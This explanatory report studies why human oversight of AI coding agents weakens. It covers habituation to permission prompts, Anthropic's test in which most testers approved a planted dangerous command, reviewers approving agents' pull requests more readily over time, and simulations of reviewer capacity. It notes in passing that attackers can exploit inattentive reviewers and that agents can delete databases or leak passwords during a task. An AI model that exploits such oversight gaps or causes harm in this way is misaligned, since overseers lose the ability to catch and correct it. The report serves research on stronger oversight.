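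A reviewer can override an alert and still act on its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020. The most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). In about 60% of overrides, therefore, the doctor still prescribed the drug but reported following the advice. Some may have picked a reason out of habit, but using the override rate alone to measure neglect would count all of these overrides as failures.

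Reviewers are sometimes right to dismiss an alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompts doctors to verify the medicines a patient took before admission. It fires if the doctor opens the task before the pharmacist has finished their part, when there is nothing useful for the doctor to do.

Alarms from patient monitors have a similar record. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Nurses ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled a patient's decline, and in some hospitals staff turned alarms off. The count doesn't measure the size of the effects, but it shows that the problem extends beyond prescribing.

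High override rates are not inevitable. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* examined 46,212 medication alerts in Saudi Arabia and found that doctors accepted 71% to 78% of them, depending on the department. Acceptance was highest in the emergency room, which suggests that time pressure does not always make people dismiss alerts.

### Alerts that kept working

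One large hospital's first alerting system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and brought back a more selective version with 75% fewer alerts. Doctors accepted the new alerts more readily, according to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*. But the redesign changed both the number and quality of alerts, so it doesn't show which change raised acceptance.

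A narrowly targeted alert can hold people's attention for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* followed a warning about certain painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break those drugs down. Clinicians accepted it 60% of the time in 2020, 66% in 2022 and 60% in 2024, with no significant trend. It appeared about 12 times a week in 2024 across all the departments that used it, so each clinician would rarely have seen it.

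Other hospitals have graded alerts by severity, or required doctors to give a reason before overriding a serious one. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that both approaches were feasible at single sites, which is weaker evidence than a comparison across hospitals.

Timing also matters. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that alerts shown when a doctor opens a patient's chart are easy to dismiss, because the doctor has opened it for another purpose. Some staff reported little fatigue because they had never relied on the alerts. Similarly, developers who don't complain about approval prompts could be people who never relied on them.

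A drug alert appears because the software has found a possible problem with that prescription, but most approval prompts in a coding agent's manual mode appear only because of the type of action, so they give the developer very little reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

### Security warnings

Web browsers and phones offer a closer comparison, since people must also judge their warnings about technical risks in the middle of another task. People heed some warnings even when clicking through is easy, but the results depend heavily on the warning. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, but 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections.

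Anthony Vance and colleagues studied habituation directly in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They recorded people's brain activity and eye movements while repeatedly showing them warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered between days. It fell much less when the warnings changed in appearance.

Brain activity does not show whether someone makes a good decision, so the researchers also ran a three-week field experiment with permission warnings on phones. People who saw the standard warnings heeded them less and less, while those who saw warnings that varied in appearance remained more careful. This is good evidence for habituation, which the hospital study failed to find, and that varying the appearance of warnings helps even when their number stays the same.

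Varying the design of an approval prompt would probably get more developers to look at it, but it wouldn't help them work out what an unfamiliar command does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that most research on permission prompts comes from outside software development, so the size of the effect may not carry over to developers.

### Reviewers who approve more over time

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same decline among people who review agents' pull requests. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 GitHub reviewers over about seven months in 2025. Each reviewer had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests.

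The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth. This overstates the change for a typical reviewer if the latest tenth contains more reviews by the busiest people. When each reviewer's history is split in half, the approval rate rises from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

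Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines, with the average falling from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which Yu and colleagues think reflects a longer queue. They conclude that habituation under a growing workload fits the data better than earned trust alone.

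That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the data. If agents' code improved, reviewers would find fewer faults, so they would approve more and comment less without becoming careless. Yu and colleagues found that pull requests did not get smaller, and that approvals of human code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not growing more lenient in general. But both findings are also compatible with better agents. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly, and without such a measure they cannot determine whether reviewers had good reason to trust the agents or were paying less attention.

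### Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers

Planting a dangerous request removes this ambiguity, because the researcher knows the reviewer should have refused it. Anthropic reported a large test of this kind in its August 2026 announcement.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. They knew it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was different, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared it with auto mode's decision on the same command.

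The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked it in 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the overlap follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
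| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using these testers as a second check after auto mode would have added very little. Together they would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, when they should have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

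Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat.

Fatigue within the session cannot account for most of the misses, because the testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. Keeping everyone as attentive as they were at the start would raise the catch rate to only about 17%. Some testers may have arrived with habits from months of using coding agents, and others may not have understood the command or may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

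### Doubts about the test

Anthropic designed the comparison, makes the product that won it and published the result in the announcement of that product's new default. The use of an outside vendor makes the result more credible, and the gap is far too large for chance to explain. But the announcement does not list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was or whether the commands suited auto mode's rules. It also leaves out how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so readers can't calculate their sensitivity or criterion.

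The testers also had no project of their own to protect. Developers have more to lose from a command that would delete their work, and they know which files matter. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. These two differences have opposite effects, and the study gives no way to estimate either.

The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than the overall gap. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, not the same people before and after 50 prompts. People who reach 50 prompts may be those who click fastest. Suppose careful testers catch 25% of dangerous commands and hurried ones catch 5%, however many prompts they have seen. If 60% of the people tested early are careful, the early rate is 17%. If only hurried testers reach 50 prompts, the late rate is 5%, though nobody has become less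 attentive. This is an extreme case, but a milder version could explain part of the fall. The announcement doesn't give the number of testers in each group or the method used to choose when the dangerous prompt appeared.

Yan's study suggests that people can do much better under other conditions. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and seven described something they had not asked for. While 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, only 21% approved a public post that the user was travelling. None of the participants worked in software, and most of the actions that went beyond the task were unwanted rather than dangerous, so the two catch rates are not directly comparable.

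Yan's results also suggest that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. In another group, a model cleared eight of the 18 actions and left people to decide the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. They blocked 53.9% of these seven, slightly less than people who reviewed all 18 actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, but raising the share of unwanted requests from seven in 18 to seven in ten didn't help either.

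Willison pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the commands. That share may be higher for less obvious dangers. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent test of an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed significantly more than Anthropic had reported, particularly because it did not check some file edits. The 89% figure therefore applies to clearly dangerous commands that reach the reviewer. This also makes the human result look worse, because people missed most of these easy cases.

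### A model in which asking more makes things worse

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to ask how often software should pass actions to a person who tires. If the person never tired, passing on every action would be safest. Turan instead assumes that the reviewer is perfect up to some number of requests, the capacity *C*, and then gets steadily worse. The chance of catching a dangerous action at request number *n* is:

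*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points per request, to 60% at request 45 and 20% at request 65, and stays at 20% after that.

Turan applied this to 125 actions, of which he had labelled 83 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A model scored the risk of each action, and the software sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. Escalating all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Escalating only the 80 riskiest (64%) let 42% through, even though some dangerous actions then went ahead without review.

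A simplified calculation shows why. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the requests, a reviewer who sees all 125 requests catches on average 48.5% of the dangerous ones, or about 40 of the 83. A reviewer who sees only 80 requests catches 64.5% of the dangerous ones among them, and so catches at least as many if 63 of the 80 are dangerous. The filter could therefore miss up to 20 dangerous actions without reducing the number caught.

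However, the filter has to be better than chance. If it picked 80 actions at random, about 53 would be dangerous and the reviewer would catch about 34, fewer than if they looked at everything. Leaving out requests helps only when most of those left out are harmless and would have used up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrived.

Turan found the same pattern for other capacities:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
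|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed how this reviewer behaves rather than measuring it, and he says that the result follows from the assumption. His reviewer starts at 100% and never falls below 20%, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% at their best. Two thirds of the actions in his model were dangerous, whereas almost all of a real agent's actions are harmless. The model also includes no breaks, though attention to security warnings partly recovered between days in the experiment by Vance and colleagues.

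*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports another simulation, with a less definite result. In it, each prompt in a session of ten tasks makes the next approval more likely, and the best policy changed with the assumed strength of that effect. The paper concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter, which agrees with the break-even calculation above.

Fatigue is a security problem as well as a source of accidents, because an attacker can take advantage of a reviewer who has stopped reading.

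### An experiment on developers' own projects

To find out how much the number of prompts matters, researchers would have to assign it at random. Developers could work on their own projects for several weeks, with some seeing about five prompts a day and others 20 or 80. Occasionally a prompt would display a dangerous command in place of a harmless one, as in Anthropic's test, but approving it would run only the harmless command. With random assignment, the researchers could rule out the possibility that hurried people simply end up in the longer sessions.

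The researchers would plant each command at a random moment and count needless refusals as well as catches. With one planted command per developer, about 100 developers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 17% versus 5%. Detecting a difference of 17% versus 12% would take almost 800 per group.

The same experiment could separate the three causes. Some developers would see prompts that change in appearance, which should help if habituation is the cause. Others would have an agent that continues with different work while a prompt waits, which should relieve overload. A third group would use software that removes most of the harmless prompts and leaves the dangerous ones, so the remaining prompts would be more worth reading. This group would also see fewer prompts, so it would need a comparison group with equally few prompts but the usual share of dangerous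 ones.

An outside organisation should run the test and publish the commands afterwards. It would need a company's cooperation to change the text of the prompts, and the developers' consent to occasional false prompts. Giving consent would make the developers somewhat more alert, but Anthropic's testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, and 910 of the 1,053 still approved the dangerous command.

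## What the falling intervention rate shows

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that the company's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. The agent may have made fewer mistakes, staff may have learned which of its work they could safely leave alone, or they may have stopped noticing mistakes they would once have caught. The average doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and some other ways of counting show no fall.

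### Sessions, turns and actions

The size of the fall depends on the unit. Interventions per session fell by 39%, but if an average session had 100 tool calls in August and 200 in December, interventions per 100 calls would have fallen from 5.4 to 1.65, or 69%.

The doubling is an assumption, though earlier data make it plausible. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts of Anthropic staff from February and August 2025. Over those six months, the average length of the longest unbroken chain of tool calls in a transcript rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while the average number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Task difficulty also rose, from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

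These figures can't be combined with the later ones into a longer series. The figure for August 2025 is 4.1 human turns per transcript in one report and 5.4 interventions per session in the other, so the reports must count different things or different sessions. If answering an approval prompt counts as an intervention, a developer who turned on auto-approve would also lower the average without watching the agent any less closely.

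The February 2026 study includes several other measures of human involvement:

| Measure | Unit | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions by Anthropic's staff | Per session | August to December 2025 | 5.4 to 3.3 |
| Full auto-approve | Share of sessions | Users with under 50 sessions, then with 750 | About 20% to over 40% |
| Interruptions | Share of turns | Users with about 10 sessions, then more experienced users | 5% to about 9% |
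| Some human involvement | Share of tool calls | Simplest tasks, then complex ones | 87% to 67% |

Only the first row shows a change between two dates. The others compare users with different amounts of experience, or tasks of different difficulty.

Anthropic's interruption rates are shares of turns, although The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes them as shares of "work steps". Turns in Anthropic's later sample averaged around ten actions each. At that average, a user who interrupts 9% of turns interrupts fewer than 1% of actions.

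Data from other companies can have the same problem. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which combines Claude Code records with GitHub data, studies supervision by grouping turns into sessions, because productivity measures fit sessions better than turns. But interventions per session can fall simply because people split their work into more sessions.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's figures on experience come from people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. The more experienced users interrupted the agent more often, but they may not have intervened more overall. Someone who reviews every action before it runs can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Suppose a new user sees three prompts per turn (a guess) and refuses 7% of them, in line with the 93% approval rate that Anthropic reported in March 2026. They would refuse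 something in about one turn in five. If they later switched to auto-approve and interrupted 9% of turns, they would interrupt more than before but stop the agent less often in total. Refusals and interruptions therefore need to be counted together.

The experienced users are also an unusual group. To reach 750 sessions by mid-February 2026, someone who signed up in September would have needed about five sessions a day. People who disliked the product or had a bad accident with it had probably left by then. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that manual approval was the default, so some newcomers may not have changed the setting yet.

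The figures for complex tasks are more worrying, because people were involved in a smaller share of the agent's actions than on simpler tasks. The figures come from Claude's classification of tool calls made through Anthropic's API. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. The difficulty of approving many steps would reduce human involvement even if people had not come to trust the agent more.

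Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. If better models were the only cause, turn length should have jumped whenever Anthropic released one. Anthropic therefore suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed.

But this evidence covers only one turn in a thousand, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic thinks this may be because the number of users doubled in about a month and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. If so, changes in who uses the product and for what can change such figures substantially, even if no one becomes more or less careful.

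### Half of all prompts

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, gathered almost 18,000 sessions from outside Anthropic. They come from more than 700 public GitHub projects whose developers had chosen to log their work with coding agents. The researchers first released the data in April 2026 and had more than tripled the number of sessions by September.

In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back afterwards by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic had reported.

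The rates at which developers objected to the results stayed roughly stable from January to September, even as the agent wrote more of the code. The share of sessions in which it wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which the researchers call vibe coding, rose from under 20% in February to over 50%.

The same data look less reassuring when measured per tool call. The whole collection contains about 2 million tool calls and 229,000 prompts, or nearly nine calls per prompt. If Claude Code sessions had the same ratio, users interrupted or pushed back about once every 17 calls, and interrupted about once every 190.

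Users push back about ten times as often as they interrupt, but they do so after the turn has finished. That is soon enough to get a wrong date format corrected but too late to prevent the deletion of a test database. Much of the pushback is ordinary back-and-forth, because a user who changes their mind about what they want is counted as correcting the agent.

The stability has several possible explanations besides steady attention:

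- The number of projects grew from 205 to 707 between the two releases. If each developer intervened less with experience while newcomers kept joining, the average could stay level.
- A session never enters the data if the user abandons all the agent's work, so the most emphatic rejections are missing.
- A small language model identified the pushback. It agreed with human labels on 79% of test prompts, and errors on the other 21% could hide a gradual change.

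About 16% of the sessions also come from one project, run by the company that makes the logging tool.

Users are especially likely to interrupt Claude Code when it presents a finished plan. The tool call that presents the plan makes up 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often redirect the agent just before it starts changing code. This fits the high rejection rate for plans that Anthropic reported, and it suggests that people intervene more readily when they can see what the agent intends to do.

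The same data show that frequent intervention does not guarantee secure code. Users pushed back at about the same rate whether the agent wrote all the code or only some of it. But a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines in changes the agent wrote entirely, compared with 0.15 where people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 where people wrote everything. The projects may differ in other ways, and a third of the scanner's findings came from a single rule about build settings. Still, users who complain about a broken button may not notice that the code behind it is insecure.

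### What a 97% approval rate means

Neither the 93% approval rate in Anthropic's March 2026 article nor the 97% in its August announcement proves that people had stopped reading. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 requests are dangerous:

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99% |
| Careful | 9 of 10 | 21 of 990 | 97% |
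| Careless | 1 of 10 | 29 of 990 | 97% |

The careful and careless reviewers have the same approval rate, and the perfect reviewer has the highest. Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers is better evidence of inattention than approval rates are.

The change between the two rates is more interesting than either rate alone. The share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3%, by more than half. Over the same months many users were also removing prompts altogether. Anthropic gives these figures for June 2026:

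- 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. This share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
- 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules such as one for all Python commands, which Anthropic considers practically the same.
- 62% had at some point turned permission prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
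- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts off.

The announcement leaves unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, nearly half of all active users had given the agent almost unlimited use of the command line. In the second case, about a quarter had.

These settings should have raised the refusal rate. If a user refuses seven of 100 prompts and then writes a rule that removes 50 they would have approved, they now refuse seven of 50, or 14%. The refusal rate fell instead, perhaps because the agent made fewer objectionable requests or because users became less careful. The two figures may also cover different groups of users or use different methods of averaging, since Anthropic doesn't describe the sample behind either one.

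The settings are not direct evidence of inattention either. A developer who turns prompts off may be working in a sandbox with nothing valuable inside, and Anthropic doesn't report how many developers were doing so. But the popularity of rules that allow all Python commands suggests that many users wanted fewer interruptions and didn't work out which commands were safe.

### A closer look at the 400 reviewers

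The same question applies to reviews of finished code. The 400 GitHub reviewers studied by Yu and colleagues raised their approval rate for agents' pull requests by about seven percentage points. They also commented less and requested changes half as often, in 5.6% of reviews instead of 11.2%.

Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to habituation. Without a direct measure of code quality, they try to rule out better agents indirectly.

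The researchers first tested whether approvals rose with the date, as they should if agents were improving, or with the number of reviews a person had done, as they should if reviewers were habituating. They fitted a model with both variables for each of 343 reviewers. The number of reviews predicted approval for 65% of them, and the date added little. However, a reviewer's count rises as time passes, so the model can separate the two only through uneven gaps between reviews, and half of the 400 reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer.

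If one company had improved its agent, approvals should have risen mainly for that agent. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by similar amounts for GitHub's Copilot (9.8 percentage points), Codex (9.4) and Cognition's Devin (8.7). This suggests that the reviewers had changed, but all the agents received updates during 2025, so they could have improved together. The estimates are also unstable, since Codex's rise was only 1.8 points across all its repeat reviewers.

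For comparison, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of 6,618 pull requests that people wrote in the same projects. In January 2025, the approval rate for these was about seven percentage points higher than for agents' pull requests. By June, it was about ten points lower.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Only 728 people appear in both sets of reviews, and too few of them had enough reviews over time to compare each person with themselves. The human pull requests may also have become harder if developers increasingly gave routine work to agents, and harder work would draw more objections.

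Yu and colleagues also take the fall in comments as a sign of declining effort, but a shift towards approval would reduce comments even if reviewers read every line as carefully as before. A GitHub reviewer can approve a pull request, request changes or only comment, and the last two normally involve writing something. Counting comments only in reviews that ended in approval would be a fairer test.

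The most important data missing from the study are the defects that people later found in the approved code. The extra trust was justified if defects per approved pull request stayed level or fell while approvals rose, but reviewers were missing more if the defect rate rose. Yu and colleagues recommend that teams show reviewers their own approval trend alongside such defect data.

### Anthropic's workforce in 2026

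*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. The researchers call human attention the bottleneck and describe staff spending more time on "meta-work", such as monitoring groups of agents and building tools to show what they are doing.

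According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, this kind of work grew from 10% to 22% of the total. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The waiting helps oversight, because an agent waiting for instructions isn't doing anything that needs watching.

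A year earlier, staff described much closer checking. In Anthropic's August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers, more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, though their answers were not anonymous and they understood the phrase in different ways. Since then, the amount of work to check has grown so much that some staff may intervene less because they never see most of it, a problem that better concentration wouldn't fix.

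In the 2026 report, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters' output grew substantially, and engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code at about the same rate as human-written code, according to the Korean summary. This is some of the best available evidence that people were right to rely on the agents.

This evidence has limits. The engineers chose whether to adopt agents, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Someone also has to notice a fault before removing the code, so a team that stopped looking would also have a low reversal rate. The measure covers only code, so it would miss a deleted database or a leaked password.

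### How one average fits opposite explanations

If every intervention corrected a mistake, the number per session would be the product of three quantities:

interventions = tool calls × mistakes per call × share of mistakes corrected

Anthropic published only the result. The invented figures below reproduce its averages in two ways, again assuming that calls per session doubled:

| | Tool calls | Mistakes | Share corrected | Interventions | Mistakes missed |
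|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 100 | 6 | 90% | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| December, better agent | 200 | 3.7 | 90% | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| December, less attentive person | 200 | 12 | 27.5% | 3.3 | 8.7 |

Both versions of December have the same number of interventions, but one person misses fewer mistakes than in August and the other misses more than 14 times as many.

Justified trust falls somewhere between these cases. A developer may correct a smaller share of mistakes because they have learned that most are easy to fix later. They can ignore a clumsy variable name without much risk as long as they still stop the deletion. So someone has to count the missed mistakes and also estimate how much harm each would do.

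Better agents are very probably part of the explanation. According to the February study, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks from Anthropic's staff doubled between August and December 2025. But Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded, and if the user overlooked a mistake, the session contains no complaint to mark it as a failure. The share of agent-written code that survived into SWE-chat users' commits also rose, from 44.3% in the April release to 59.4% in September. Baumann and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity in their vibe coding results, where a higher survival rate could reflect either better code or less scrutiny.

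The similar rate of reversals at Anthropic is evidence that the falling intervention rate reflects justified trust, and the extra vulnerabilities in vibe-coded work are evidence against this. Both findings may be right, since the first comes from a company with expert staff and the second from a wide range of public projects.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) also provides direct evidence that people defer to agents without good reason. In a randomized trial, 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If the agent was equally likely to favour either of two options, analysts who ignored it would have agreed with it half the time, whatever their own preferences.

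Because the assignment was random, analysts can't have followed the agent's advice so often because it was better. But the trial concerned judgment calls, which often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. Analysts who accept an agent's choice of method might also still stop it from deleting their data. The result mainly shows that agreement with an agent is weak evidence that a person has checked its work.

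The evidence that people often check agents poorly is much stronger than the evidence that their checking has got worse. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions, and the analysts' trial measured deference at only one point in time, so neither shows that people used to be more vigilant. If people never checked well, the fall in interventions from 5.4 to 3.3 is probably due more to the agents and the tasks than to a loss of attention.

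### Data that would decide

Three tests would help to separate the explanations, because each predicts something different:

| Test | Better agents | Justified trust | Lost vigilance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same agent version while users gain experience | Interventions stay level | Users let more cheap mistakes pass | Users let more costly mistakes pass too |
| Plant the same mistakes early and late in a user's first year | Users catch as many as before | Users still catch the costly ones | Users catch fewer of both kinds |
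| Switch users to a weaker agent without telling them when | Interventions rise at once | Interventions rise once users notice | Interventions hardly rise |

The last two tests would need the users' consent and projects where a missed mistake could do no real harm. The first could use ordinary records if enough people stay on one version for several months.

Companies could also audit the actions that nobody stopped. Experts with the full log, the user's instructions and plenty of time would judge random samples from two dates. This would supply the two quantities missing from the formula, the number of mistakes and the share that people corrected. Random sampling would be slow if harmful actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, the experts would have to judge 30,000 to find about 30. They could save time by sampling deletions, uploads and permission changes at a higher rate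 than file searches, then weighting the results to correct for the difference.

Anthropic can link a Claude Code user's sessions over time, so it could start by using its existing records to follow the same users across model changes. It could report their refusals, interruptions and later corrections separately, each per 100 tool calls. A sudden drop in these rates when users moved to a new model would suggest that the agent had improved, while a steady decline on an unchanged model would suggest that the users had changed.

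## Whether reviewing the finished work can replace checking the steps

If people rarely catch a dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones, one answer is to stop asking them to check each command. The agent would work without interruption, and a person would review only the finished work. In the invoice task, the developer would read two edits and one new line in the package list instead of checking ten tool calls. They could do this at a convenient time, run the code and ask a colleague for a second opinion. Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues showed that some developers already work this way.

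Reviewing the finished work can replace checking the steps only if any harm is visible in that work and the reviewer finds it. The second condition is easier to test, because researchers can plant a defect in code and see which reviewers notice it.

### Silent defects in short programs

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each in a laboratory. Most participants rated their Python skills as intermediate. For each task, they read a list of requirements and had a coding agent write one function. They could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, and the researchers told them these checks covered only basic functionality.

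The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Its code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements but passed the checks.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable outcome (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was about as high when they had fixed the defect, so a team could not identify bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they were.

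Time was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, which fits with reading and thinking. A tool that measured oversight by counting keystrokes would not record this time.

Skill mattered too. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

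### Where the checking broke down

The billing task shows how carefully a reviewer has to choose what to check. The agent had to total each member's charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this. A test with a cancelled charge is more specific, but it would miss the error because the code handled cancellations correctly.

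A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the full charge still owing. They then had to realise that the balance should be zero, correct the code and test it again. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks:

| Furthest point reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
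| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In more than half of the misses, participants had checked the code generally without asking what in particular might be wrong. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, as developers in the earlier interviews did. Only nine of the 43 misses happened after the participant had produced evidence of the defect, so a clearer display of test results would have helped in few cases. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools could instead point out untested requirements, but they did not try this.

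Billing was the easiest of the six tasks, and nine of 12 participants fixed its defect. Only one of 12 fixed the defect in a timetable task, where the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" and so merged classes that ran back to back. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

### The effect of feedback and visible failures

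After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 10 of 36 (28%) to 18 of 35 (51%). Participants went beyond the required checks in about 91% of tasks in both rounds, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. One participant, who had failed a task after feeling sure of all three, began to suspect a trap and checked more thoroughly.

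Practice may explain part of this improvement. If the feedback explains the rest, it will be hard to reproduce at work, where a silent defect may never surface, or may surface months later in someone else's bug report.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had produced one correct solution in between. The difference is statistically significant, though the second figure comes from just six people.

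The numbers are also odd for an effect that simply wears off. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed 39% of silent defects, so a fading warning should have returned people to about that level, not to 9%. The 50% rate straight after a failure is only modestly higher than 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

The catch rate in real work could be higher or lower than in the experiment. Participants had little to lose from a faulty function, and one said the tasks felt low-stakes, so someone responsible for a real billing system might check harder. But the functions were short, the requirements were always at hand, and two thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, which may have made faults easier to catch. Real changes can span many files, most of them without faults, and GitHub reviewers became more willing to approve agents' pull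 requests during 2025.

### Harm that never reaches the code

Even a perfect review of the invoice code would not reveal the deleted database or the password sent to the model's provider. Harmless behaviour needs a separate test, because an agent can produce a correct result and still cause harm along the way.

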